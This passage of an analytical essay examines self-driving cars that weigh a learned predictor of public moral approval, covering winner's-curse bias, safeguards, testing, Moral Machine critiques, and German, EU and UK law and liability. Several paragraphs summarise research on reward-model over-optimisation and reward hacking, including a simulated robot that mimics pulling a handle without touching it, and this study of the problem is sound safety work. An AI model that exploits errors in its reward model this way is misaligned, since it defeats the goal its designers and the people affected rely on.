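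Smith and Winkler correct for this by pulling each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulling harder when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose manoeuvres in general have a mean rating of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A familiar manoeuvre with a prediction of 0.6 and an error of 0.1 drops to 0.56. An unfamiliar one with a prediction of 0.7 and an error of 0.4 drops to 0.46, so the familiar one now ranks higher. If all the errors were the same size, the correction would lower these scores without changing their order. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overestimating the winner from choosing the wrong option, and finds that the best correction depends on which mistake the decision-maker wants to avoid.

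The correction needs a realistic error size for each action, which a good result on held-out data doesn't provide. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that the winner's curse can persist even when a model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and when researchers choose a policy using one set of data and evaluate it using another. They simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, built so that no assignment could do better than a random one. Evaluating the new assignments with a predictive model, as is usual, still produced estimated employment gains of around 60 per cent.

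One cause of these errors is that most training methods pull predictions towards an average where data are scarce. A response predictor with few examples of cars mounting the pavement might therefore rate the manoeuvre as mildly unpopular, even though it would outrage people. A second predictor trained on different answers would probably make the same mistake, so a manufacturer cannot use the second predictor to prove that its cars have become more acceptable. The manufacturer has to ask people about the manoeuvres the controller chose.

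### Training a controller against the predictor

A controller that uses the predictor while driving can exploit its errors only by choosing among the manoeuvres the planner proposes. Training a driving network against a reward model removes that limit, because the network can learn to produce new manoeuvres. Suppose raters approved of cars that slowed down near cyclists, and the reward model learned to score the slowing but gave little weight to the distance between car and cyclist. The network could earn a high reward by braking lightly and then passing too close. Each round of training would make this behaviour more common, although few of the original ratings concerned anything like it.

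Researchers call it reward-model over-optimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. Most measurements of this come from language models, usually with a larger model in place of human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which true reward rose and then declined as training moved the model away from its starting point.

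Aouad and colleagues measured how well more data postpones the problem. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40 per cent, so buying more ratings would help a carmaker, but slowly.

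The problem can appear without training. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, much as a controller picks from a planner's list. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that with 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1 per cent of scores about half the time. By the same calculation, with 32 independent candidates it comes from the top 1 per cent 27 per cent of the time and from the top 5 per cent 81 per cent of the time. An ordinary accuracy figure averages over the whole range, so it can hide errors among the highest scores.

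The effect of choosing the best-rated option depends on how the prediction errors are distributed. In Gui and colleagues' analysis, choosing from more answers keeps helping if the errors follow a bell curve, but the benefit eventually disappears if very large errors are common enough. If the errors are largest for the worst answers, choosing the best-rated one can be worse than picking at random. This last case is worrying for cars because terrible manoeuvres are rare in driving data and a predictor is likely to be least certain about them.

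Gui and colleagues' measurements are more reassuring than the theory. Only six of 65 combinations of reward model and task had top-scoring answers that were worse than average, and all six involved the same set of programming problems. In one of the six, the model did best when choosing between two answers, and its choices were correct 5.9 percentage points less often when it chose among 32. Three others did worse than random selection from the start. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures almost as well as the researchers' special test of the top scores, so a standard test still has some use.

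In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each selected from up to 405 answers. The standard model scored its selections higher than the other two scored theirs, but the model standing in for human judges rated the standard model's selections lowest.

The best evidence from outside language models comes from simulated robots. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a planner proposed many movements, and a scorer trained on preferences chose among them. On a drawer-opening task, one scorer was right on 88 per cent of held-out comparisons, but its scores correlated only 0.07 with the true reward across the planner's 256 proposals. The robot lifted its hand into an area absent from the training data. With a scorer trained on human labels, it made a pulling motion in front of the handle without touching it. Searching harder reduced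 the true reward on all but one task when the scorer was learned, but on only one task when the scorer was perfect.

Two driving studies show related failures, although neither concerns moral judgment. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) further trained a driving planner using a reward for the trajectories it planned. Its score for planned trajectories rose, but its success rate fell from 84.4 to 78.1 per cent in closed-loop tests, where each action affects what the planner faces next. The success rate reached 95.2 per cent when training also followed the car's motion as it carried out the plan.

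*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two loopholes in the score that accompanies Xu and colleagues' human-rated Waymo scenes. The score compares a planned path with the rated paths only at three and five seconds, so the car could wander in between. It also counts only the best match, so a model could learn to copy whichever highly rated path is easiest. The researchers closed the first loophole by checking every second, and the second by averaging over the rated paths with fixed weights. They could find both by reading the score's formula, which isn't possible when the score comes from a neural network trained on ratings. The learned reward in Mbrice and colleagues' crash controller may also have a loophole, since it levelled off while the controller's utilitarian performance kept falling, but this case is too small to settle much.

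### When the car misreads the scene

Errors can also come from outside the predictor, because the car predicts the response to the scene as its sensors and software represent it. Even a predictor that predicts people's responses perfectly will give the wrong score if the software has misclassified a pedestrian as a bin.

Suppose the car detects a shape at the kerb in poor light. The perception system gives a 70 per cent chance that it is a bin and a 30 per cent chance that it is a pedestrian about to cross. The responses below are invented and use the scale from −1 to +1.

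| Candidate action | If a bin | If a pedestrian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | +0.5 | −0.9 | +0.08 |
| Slow down | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.31 |

A controller that considers only the likelier perception keeps its speed, because +0.5 beats +0.1. One that averages over both slows down. For keeping speed, the calculation is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.9) = 0.08

Slowing down has the higher average whenever the estimated chance of a pedestrian is above 19 per cent, so the average is only as accurate as that estimate. If the perception system had put the chance at 10 per cent, keeping speed would have had the higher average, at 0.36 compared with 0.17.

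Averaging also assumes that disapproval is proportional to probability, which is untested. People might judge a car much more harshly than the average predicts if it kept its speed while its own software estimated a 30 per cent chance of a pedestrian.

Errors in forecasting what happens next cause the same difficulty. The predictor may rate a pass with 1.5 metres to spare when the cyclist is about to swerve round a pothole and halve the gap.

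Choosing the best-rated action also magnifies perception errors. If the software places a cyclist half a metre too far to the left, a path on the right looks safer and more considerate than it is, so the car becomes more likely to take it. The same mistake raises both the driving score J and the predicted response f, so their agreement is not evidence that the manoeuvre is sound.

### Safeguards and what they leave open

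A fixed safety constraint, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians, limits the physical harm that a bad prediction can cause. It doesn't prevent manoeuvres that are safe but resented, and it relies on the same perception system as the rest of the car. A designer could also limit how far the predictor can shift the car from its ordinary driving, as language-model developers do in training. For example, the car could use the predictor to choose only among manoeuvres whose driving score is within 0.1 of the best. A prediction error could then lower the driving score by at most 0.1. But in the earlier cyclist scene, waiting scored 0.60 and the close pass 0.80, so this limit would rule out waiting. If the law also forbade crossing the line, the car would have to make the close pass.

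An ensemble is a group of separately trained predictors. Their average is usually more accurate than any one of them, and large differences between their predictions can be a sign of an unfamiliar scene. Averaging five predictors with independent errors reduces the typical error by 55 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8 because they learned from the same survey, averaging reduces it by only 8 per cent. Five utility models without an ambulance feature would give similar predictions that were all wrong. Gui and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce this exploitation of prediction errors but don't eliminate it.

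A calibrated interval gives a range instead of a single number. Engineers can run the predictor on several hundred scenes it was not trained on, find the margin of error that covers 90 per cent of its predictions, and put that margin on either side of each new prediction. About 90 per cent of the intervals will then contain the true average response, if the new scenes come from the same distribution as those used to set the margin.

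Distribution shift breaks that condition. Suppose the intervals contain the true response in 92 per cent of overtaking scenes and 60 per cent of junction scenes. If 94 per cent of the calibration scenes involve overtaking and the rest are junctions, overall coverage is 90 per cent. In a town with an equal number of each, it drops to 76 per cent. Engineers who know the new mix can reweight the calibration scenes to match it. They cannot do this for a type of scene missing from the calibration set, because they have no errors to reweight.

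Choosing the highest score is itself a distribution shift. Take ten equally good candidates with independent, normally distributed errors and a 90 per cent interval around each. The predictor overrates any one candidate by more than the margin 5 per cent of the time, but the winner is the one with the largest error, so its true response falls below its interval with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

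With 32 candidates, the figure is 81 per cent. Engineers can avoid this by setting the margin from errors on manoeuvres that the controller selected. They would have to set it again whenever they changed λ, the planner or anything else that affects which manoeuvres the controller selects.

Another option is to choose the action whose predicted response has the highest lower bound. Suppose action A has a predicted response of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and action B has 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation measures the predictor's uncertainty about the average response, not disagreement among the public.

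| Action | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Choosing by the mean selects A, while choosing by the lower bound selects B. The designer decides how many standard deviations to subtract, and here subtracting more than half of one changes the choice to B. Aouad and colleagues cite a theoretical result that supports such caution. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that a policy trained on ordinary reward estimates can fail where one trained on cautious estimates succeeds, if the comparisons cover the relevant cases well enough.

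A lower bound protects the car only if the predictor's uncertainty estimates are high where its errors are likely to be large. If it gives the wide pass in front of an ambulance a standard deviation of 0.1, subtracting 0.1 won't stop the car from choosing that pass. The bound also doesn't help when all the candidates are equally uncertain, since it lowers every score by the same amount. With ten equally good candidates, the winner's lower bound is still above its true score by 0.54s on average.

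A cautious controller will also keep to manoeuvres that appear often in its survey. This is usually sensible, but occasionally an unusual manoeuvre is right, such as mounting an empty kerb to let a fire engine through.

### Refusing to answer at 50 kilometres an hour

A predictor can also abstain, giving no score when its uncertainty is too high. Diagnostic software can do this and leave the decision to the doctor. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres in the next second whether or not the predictor gives a score, and a car without a driver has nobody to take over.

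The designers must therefore decide in advance what the controller does when the predictor abstains. If the controller ignores the missing score, it chooses by J alone, and in the cyclist scene it would make the close pass. If it drops only the candidates without a score, it treats unknown actions as forbidden. If it keeps to its previous plan, it relies on a judgment of a scene that may have changed.

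Braking in lane will often be the safe choice, but designers who make it the fallback settle several moral questions in advance. At a moderate 3 metres per second squared, a car doing 50 kilometres an hour takes 32 metres and nearly five seconds to stop. Braking exposes the people in the vehicle behind to a possible collision in order to protect whoever is in front. It delays the car's passengers, one of whom may need a hospital. On a narrow street it may block the ambulance that caused the uncertainty, and on a level crossing it could leave the car on the tracks. The fallback may still be defensible, but it applies one response to every scene where moral judgments are hard to predict, and a single response is least likely to suit all of those scenes.

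A car that makes 36,000 plans an hour and abstains on one in 10,000 would trigger the fallback between three and four times an hour if the abstentions were spread out. A designer could require several abstentions in a row before the car brakes, but the car would then react later. Cars with the same software would also tend to abstain in the same places, so a street festival could leave a dozen of them stopped on one road.

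It would be better for researchers to ask people to rate the fallbacks like other manoeuvres, comparing braking in lane, pulling over and continuing slowly in different kinds of scene. Designers could then set a different fallback for a motorway, a level crossing and a residential street. The car would still have to recognise which kind of scene it was in.

### Testing the car and not only the predictor

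Researchers can test the predictor by giving it accurate descriptions of scenes and comparing its scores with people's ratings. To test the whole system, they let the car perceive the scene, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out, then ask people to rate what it did. The second test measures the predictor's errors on the manoeuvres it rated highest, together with any errors of perception, forecasting and control.

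The researchers should run the car both with the predictor and with λ set to zero. Suppose the results, on a scale from 0 to 1, look like this.

| Manoeuvres | Mean predicted response | Mean rating by people |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidates | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Chosen with the predictor | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Chosen with λ at zero | 0.43 | 0.44 |

A test of the predictor on random candidates would find no bias. Judging by the company's own scores, using the predictor would seem to have raised approval from 0.43 to 0.62. Measured by people's ratings, the gain was 0.01, which might not justify the extra software.

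As well as approval, the test should compare collisions, hard braking and near misses in both conditions, including those involving traffic behind the car. It should also record how often the predictor abstained and what happened in the following ten seconds. Engineers can introduce faults on purpose, such as hiding a pedestrian from one sensor or shifting a cyclist by half a metre, to find out which mistakes the safety constraints catch. These tests have to run in closed loop because other road users react to the car, and a recording cannot show whether a cyclist would have braked if the car had acted differently.

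To show with 95 per cent confidence that serious injuries occur less than once per million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive about three million kilometres on public roads without one, and repeat the test after any substantial change to the software. Most of the evidence about serious harm will therefore have to come from simulation, where programmers set how often cyclists swerve.

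## Legitimacy, law and accountability

Passing all of these tests would not settle whether a manufacturer was entitled to let predicted approval influence its car's driving. Philosophers have argued about this since the Moral Machine's results appeared in 2018. Lawmakers in Germany and the European Union have since ruled out some uses of such predictions. The question becomes practical after a crash, when an injured cyclist wants to know who decided it was acceptable for the car to pass so closely.

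### Reasons to consult the public

If self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers, a backlash that keeps them off the roads will lead to more deaths. Jean-François Bonnefon, a psychologist who helped create the Moral Machine survey, argued in Libération's *Voitures autonomes* (2017) that some accidents will cause outrage even when the car followed a respectable ethical rule. His team wanted to anticipate that outrage, not to push legislators into following the survey.

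Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, argue that the project makes people less willing to accept self-driving cars. Members of the Moral Machine team tested for this effect and found no statistical evidence of it, either in people who already knew the dilemmas or in people seeing them for the first time. The need for public acceptance is only a reason to find out how people will react. A manufacturer that expects its rule to be unpopular can explain the rule instead of changing it.

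Bonnefon also thinks that the public has a right to be heard. These decisions "cannot be left to the car makers", he told a conference in Toulouse, according to VentureBeat's *Moral Machine is learning how we want self-driving cars to kill*. In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) call for "democratic legitimacy", meaning that the communities a self-driving vehicle affects should help to guide its behaviour. They surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about a self-driving city bus. Participants gave the highest priority to safety, legality and trust, and the lowest to cost. There was also broad support for protecting all road users equally and for never taking risks to save time. No vehicle could follow the second principle literally, because any journey above walking pace takes some risk to save time.

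In Reed and colleagues' research, workshop participants strongly suggested that a self-driving vehicle should always obey the rules of the road, while survey respondents wanted it to break a rule if that would prevent an injury. Reed and colleagues suspect that people understood the scenarios differently. Whatever the cause, a predictor trained on the survey would have predicted approval for breaking a rule in such cases, even though a regulator attending the workshops would have heard the opposite.

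Another argument starts from the lack of an agreed moral theory. If nobody knows which theory is right, a car could give some weight to each. In the version that the philosophers William MacAskill and Kyle Bogosian developed, the value of an action a is

W(a) = C₁W₁(a) + C₂W₂(a) + ... + CₙWₙ(a)

where W₁(a) is how good the action is according to the first theory, and C₁ is how likely the decision-maker thinks that theory is to be correct. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, adapt the formula so that a survey can supply the numbers. They sort respondents into a few classes with distinct moral preferences, treat each class as holding a theory, and replace C with the share of the population in that class. This keeps minority views visible that a single average might lose.

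The replacement also changes what the formula means. If 70 per cent of people hold a theory, a randomly chosen person holds it with probability 0.7, but that does not make the theory 70 per cent likely to be correct. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet gives some reason to trust the majority view in a large group. If 10,000 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each person's chance is 49 per cent, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time, and researchers cannot tell from a survey which chance applies to its respondents.

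### From approval to rightness

Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, breaks the argument for using public preferences into four steps:

1. Find out what the public prefers.
2. Claim popular acceptance for those preferences, and persuade owners and manufacturers that cars programmed with them have the best solutions.
3. Presume that this agreement gives the preferences a moral licence.
4. Treat the licence as permission to program cars to spare or condemn people outside them.

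Harris argues that the Moral Machine fails at all four steps. The most important gap is before the third step, because evidence that people accept something does not show that it is morally permissible without a further premise, such as that a majority may decide who bears the risks of traffic.

That premise is reasonable for speed limits, which apply to everyone and which voters can change. It is much weaker when the majority shifts a risk onto a minority. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, points out that this is why the US Constitution protects minorities from majority decisions.

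Lazar and Klein (2018), in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, accept that people disagree about morality but think the way to handle this is through democratic participation rather than by adding up preferences. Citizens in a democracy debate and give one another reasons, which people don't do when they click on a picture. Participation doesn't guarantee the right answer either, but it can provide legitimacy, because people who lose the argument have had their say and can try to reverse the decision. A cyclist who objects to close passes has no comparable way to challenge a weight inside a response predictor.

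Jaques's own main objection is that the website asks the wrong question, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A company that adopts a visitor's answer about one crash applies it everywhere. She imagines a supermarket car park where every car veers away from children, even if that means hitting an elderly person. Children could run around safely, but old people could no longer go shopping. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, it would be safer to walk in the road. In *Ethics of Self-driving Cars*, Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022) describe a car that can hit a motorcyclist who wears a helmet, hit one who does not, or drive into a fallen beam and kill its passenger. Hitting the rider with the helmet may save a life, but if every car did so, riders would have a reason not to wear helmets.

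These examples overstate what a rule for unavoidable crashes would do. If a car has to choose between a child and a pensioner once in many millions of journeys, the rule will barely change the risk of going shopping. Jaques's argument is stronger for everyday driving, which she discusses less. A fleet that gives one group slightly less room does so on every street, thousands of times a day, so members of that group could well start avoiding the road.

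Researchers could partly meet Jaques's objection by asking people about rules instead of single crashes. Bigman and Gray did this when they asked how cars should be programmed, and most respondents chose to treat young and old equally. But respondents would also need an estimate of how each rule would change the streets. Jaques would often rather change the situation, with guardrails, better crossings and clear sightlines. A response predictor cannot identify such changes because it only scores the actions open to the car.

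### The authors' reply

The Moral Machine team accepts much of this. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, they write that nobody should translate the preferences directly into policy or give them to engineers to program into cars. They want the data to inform experts, who might use public opinion to break a tie or to prepare for the public's reaction when they decide against it.

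Experts are most likely to be divided on the hardest questions, so a survey used to break ties would often help decide them. The reply also applies only to surveys that people read before they make a rule. In a controller that adds λf to a driving score, no expert considers the prediction before the car acts on it. Harris's criticism therefore applies more directly to such a controller, and to Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system, than to the survey itself.

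Other critics object to using the survey even as advice. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin titled their 2019 letter to Nature *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines* describes the experiment as essentially a market survey about the acceptance of a dangerous technology. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the philosopher Hubert Etienne argues that the experiment's methods are not sound enough to support automated ethical decisions. In the abstract of a University of Oxford talk, *When AI ethics goes astray*, he also calls computational social choice, the approach behind the voting system, a great danger to democracies.

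*Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Paulo and Kirchmair, 2025) adopts a method by Julian Savulescu and colleagues in which a policy has more support the better it matches both public preferences and serious moral theories. Researchers first "launder" the preferences, for example by offering respondents the option of equal treatment. In *Enter Technico*, a review of the book, Hölzer (2025) objects that it largely leaves open how to balance preferences against theories. The method needs to specify, for example, whether to adopt a rule that 80 per cent of people favour but every serious theory condemns.

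On present arguments, people's average moral response can justify investigating a rule but is a poor reason to adopt it. The case for relying on it is strongest when a car must choose between manoeuvres that are lawful, similarly safe and fair to everyone involved, such as whether to let another car merge. The lack of a moral premise to justify following the average response matters less when the choice has less effect on anyone's safety or rights.

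### Age, status and the German rule

Surveys and expert opinion conflict most sharply over personal characteristics. Moral Machine visitors preferred to spare young people and people of high status. The German Ethics Commission, a government-appointed group of specialists in ethics, law and technology, published guidelines in 2017 that prohibit any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable.

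Many respondents agree with the commission on status. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their reply to Bigman and Gray, report that when visitors could correct their preferences on the website's sliders, the most common setting for status was equality, although their choices had favoured people of high status. Awad and colleagues think these people would probably be unhappy if a car acted on their choices. A predictor fitted to those choices would therefore misrepresent their views, whatever the law says. On age, respondents' slider settings still favoured the young, so the conflict with the commission remains.

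The commission's position on numbers is less clear. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The Behavioral Scientist article sees these positions as contradictory. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish between when engineers write the rule and when a crash happens. Before anyone knows who will be in danger, a rule that injures fewer people can lower everybody's risk. When a car must hit either two people or one, the same rule sacrifices a particular person who gains nothing from it.

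Surveys show strong support for saving the larger group, although Hölzer disputes one of the figures. He suspects that the 81.6 per cent in Bigman and Gray's second study was the share who chose equal treatment, not the share who chose to save more lives. Awad and colleagues write in their reply that the question about saving more lives was the only one on which equal treatment was not the most common answer, which counts against his reading.

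Kirchmair recounts in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that Germany put the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics into law in 2021, and the European Union followed in 2022. Under section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act, as enacted, an autonomous car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and put human life first. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh the lives by personal characteristics.

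EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, contained a similar ban when the Commission adopted it. It also forbids ranking the protection of people outside the car below that of its occupants. Evans and colleagues' example ranking, with young pedestrians at the top, would break the ban on using personal characteristics. Neither text treats the number of people as a personal characteristic.

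Both bans concern situations where the car cannot avoid endangering someone's life. Their wording does not clearly cover a car that leaves more room for a child than for an adult on an ordinary street. A designer can defend that extra room, because a child is more likely to step out unexpectedly and the EU regulation calls for cars to consider road users' vulnerability. A designer would have no such defence for leaving less room for old people because survey respondents value them less, even where the bans did not apply.

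### Why deleting the age feature may not be enough

Deleting age from the predictor's inputs would be the simplest way to comply. Hölzer notes that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status anyway. But a model can still learn a preference about age from features that correlate with age, such as walking speed, a walking frame or a nearby care home.

Suppose respondents approve less of a car that brakes hard for an old person than of one that brakes hard for a young person, by 0.4 on average, and don't care how fast the person walks. In the training scenes, 70 per cent of slow walkers are old, compared with 10 per cent of other walkers. The designers delete age and keep walking speed. The model then learns these average penalties:

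| Person crossing | Share who are old | Learned penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Slow walker | 70% | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| Other walker | 10% | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |

The model now predicts 0.24 less approval for braking when the person walks slowly. Most of the original bias remains after the deletion, and it now also affects a young woman on crutches.

If the survey had varied age and walking speed independently, the share of old people would be the same in both rows and the gap would disappear. Another remedy is to keep age in the training data and then give everyone the same age when the car uses the model. With enough varied data, the model would assign the whole 0.4 to age and none to walking speed, so holding age constant would remove the bias. This works for a utility model with separate features, but a neural network that learns from video has no age input to hold constant.

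Designers can keep walking speed out of f, but the car still needs it to predict when a person will finish crossing. They should then test the whole controller on pairs of scenes that differ only in a person's apparent age, and check whether the chosen manoeuvre changes. They should also compare results for real groups of people, since edited image pairs may leave out subtler differences in how people move.

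A car can treat people unequally even without a moral score. Hölzer traces this to three sources. Sensors detect small people, including children, less easily. Training data may contain too few examples of some groups, and developers may choose models by an overall accuracy figure that hides poor results for those groups. Engineers need to record categories such as size and skin tone during testing to find these faults, so a ban on weighing personal characteristics should still allow engineers to measure them.

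### What current law means for a learned score

Traffic law settles many choices before a predictor could influence them. Since 2020, German rules have required drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist in town and 2 metres elsewhere. A closer pass is illegal no matter how many people approve of it. Under section 1e, as enacted, an autonomous car that can continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself in a minimal-risk condition, usually by stopping safely. The car then proposes a manoeuvre to a technical supervisor, a person who monitors it remotely and can approve the proposal. A high predicted rating does not replace the supervisor's decision. The detailed rules are still changing. An Act of 12 May 2026 amended the approval ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022).

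In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must issue a statement of safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government called for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. The standard concerns how well a vehicle drives, so a high average rating would not show that the vehicle had met it. If careful drivers hold back where most people would tolerate a close pass, the car should hold back too.

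WP.29, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules, scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a regulation for automated driving systems. The draft relies on audits of the manufacturer, tests, in-service monitoring and a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A predictor that can change the car's manoeuvres belongs in that safety case. The manufacturer would have to explain what happens when a prediction is wrong, and citing an accuracy figure from a survey would not be enough.

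In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. No federal agency approves a car's driving software before sale, so a moral score would not need federal approval either. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can require a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect, and the score could become part of a defect investigation. The agency's 2021 standing order, amended in June 2025, also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. These reports give the circumstances and injuries, but they would not show that a moral score had influenced the car.

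The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects. The injured person does not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. If a learned score makes a car pass cyclists dangerously, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that its engineers fitted the model carefully.

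### Who answers for a close pass

Suppose a car with a response predictor passes a cyclist too closely on a bend, and the cyclist falls and breaks a hip. Several organisations may have contributed to the injury.

| Organisation | What it controls | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Survey designer | Respondents and questions | Asked few cyclists and showed no bends |
| Model developer | Features, training and tests | Missed the exception for bends |
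| Manufacturer | λ, safety limits and release | Gave the car no minimum passing distance |
| Operator | Routes, maintenance and monitoring | Ignored earlier complaints from cyclists |
| Approving authority | Conditions of approval | Accepted an accuracy figure without testing close passes |

The manufacturer should bear the main responsibility, because it alone can reject the survey, change the model and limit the effects of a bad prediction. A survey designer who describes the sample honestly has not promised that the answers are suitable for guiding a car. The designer would be at fault for hiding a known weakness, such as having recruited almost no cyclists.

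Compensation law mostly supports the same conclusion. Under the directive, the injured cyclist can claim from the car's manufacturer and from the maker of a defective component, which could include the predictor's developer. Survey answers are harder to classify because the directive's recitals exclude mere information from the definition of a product. If they are not a product, the survey company's liability would depend mainly on its contract and on ordinary negligence law.

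An injured cyclist may be able to seek compensation from the vehicle's keeper or insurer before turning to the manufacturer. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is generally liable for injuries the vehicle causes, even without fault, and must carry insurance. In Britain, the insurer pays first when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers to the government for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator for vehicles without a responsible user on board.

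These arrangements compensate the cyclist but may not correct the fault. If the insurer pays and nobody examines the survey, the same model will rate the next pass on a bend just as highly. An authority that approves the car has a separate duty to be able to show what it checked. Its approval does not normally release the manufacturer from liability, but by approving the car it tells the public that somebody independent has checked it.

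Arfini and colleagues propose dividing the ethical decisions among the state, the manufacturer and the buyer, so that buyers reflect on choices made in their name. A buyer can reasonably choose a gentler ride or a longer route. Letting buyers choose how much room the car gives cyclists would be different, because cyclists bear the risk and have no part in the sale. It would also blur responsibility after a crash, since the manufacturer could blame the buyer for choosing the setting and the buyer could blame the manufacturer for offering it.

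### "Most people would have approved"

After the crash, the company might explain the pass by saying that most people would have approved of it. That explanation could be false. In the earlier cyclist scene, the car was not allowed to cross the solid line and λ was 0.3. The predicted response to a close pass was only 0.20, but the car passed closely anyway because the driving score outweighed the expected disapproval.

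An investigator can test the explanation by recalculating the choice with λ at zero. If the car would still have chosen the same pass, predicted approval did not change the decision. If it would have waited, the prediction did change the decision, but the company's statement is still too broad. The company can accurately say only that a model predicted that a stated group would approve of the scene as the car perceived it. To find out whether people approve of the actual manoeuvre, the company would have to show it to new respondents.

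Respondents may judge a car's decision differently once they know that somebody was hurt, as participants did in Dong and colleagues' cliff experiment. A company should therefore collect some ratings from people who see only the information available to the car at the time, so that it can distinguish disapproval of the decision from horror at the injury.

Lazar and Klein suggest imagining a human driver who defends herself after an accident by citing other people's views. If she had half a second to react and most careful drivers would have done the same, we might excuse her because we could hardly have expected better, but that would not make her action right. A manufacturer has a weaker excuse, because it had months to choose λ and could have asked cyclists before the car went on sale.

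Approval would help as a legal defence only if it bore on the standard the court was applying. Under the EU directive, that standard is the safety the public is entitled to expect. A good survey might help to show what people do expect, but they can expect less than they are entitled to. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, an American court similarly held that an industry's usual practice does not settle what reasonable care requires. Approval is no defence to breaking a clear rule, such as one on passing distance or personal characteristics.

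Survey evidence could also harm the company that relies on it. If 80 per cent of respondents approved of the car passing cyclists closely and the 20 per cent who cycled condemned it, the records would show that the company knew which group objected and released the car anyway. A company shouldn't avoid this by leaving cyclists out of the survey. Courts and regulators should treat the omission of an obviously important group as a fault in the survey.

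### What the car should record

Today's recorders are not designed to collect the data needed to answer these questions. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires cars to store events such as the system switching on, asking the driver to take over or starting an emergency manoeuvre. Section 1g of the German Act, as enacted in 2021, goes further and covers position, speed, weather and software status. It requires storage at accidents and near-accidents, among other events, but does not list scores for rejected manoeuvres.

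To reconstruct a choice that involved a response predictor, an investigator would need the following records.

| Record | What it allows an investigator to check |
|---|---|
| Perceived scene, with its uncertainty | Whether the car mistook or missed someone |
| All candidate actions | Whether a better manoeuvre was available |
| J and f for each candidate, and λ or the threshold | Whether predicted approval changed the choice |
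| Uncertainty of each prediction, and any abstention | Whether the car should have used its fallback |
| Results of legal and safety checks | Why the car excluded an action |
| Versions of the model, planner and prompt | Whether the archived software reproduces the choice |
| Surveyed population, date, questions and sample size | Whose approval the score predicted |

The company can keep the last two rows in its archive, with a reference number in the car's log. It must also keep old versions of the model in working order, because a version number is useless if nobody can run that version. It should not need respondents' names, only a clear description of who they were and how it recruited them.

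Storage is not a serious obstacle. At 320 candidate actions a second, storing J, f and the uncertainty for each as four-byte numbers takes about 14 megabytes an hour. Storing the 60 points of every trajectory as pairs of four-byte numbers takes about 550 megabytes an hour, but the car could keep these in temporary memory and save only the 30 seconds before an incident, which take up under 5 megabytes. Video would need much more storage than these numbers.

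Deciding what counts as an incident is harder. A cyclist who is frightened but not hit may complain two days later about an event that didn't trigger a recording. The car could keep the small score log for several weeks, and people outside the car could be given an easy way to report a time and place. But the log also reveals where the passengers went. Reed and colleagues found broad support for sharing data with insurers and the police if companies do so transparently and within privacy law. A company could meet that condition by encrypting the log, deleting it after a fixed period and giving access only for a stated complaint or investigation.

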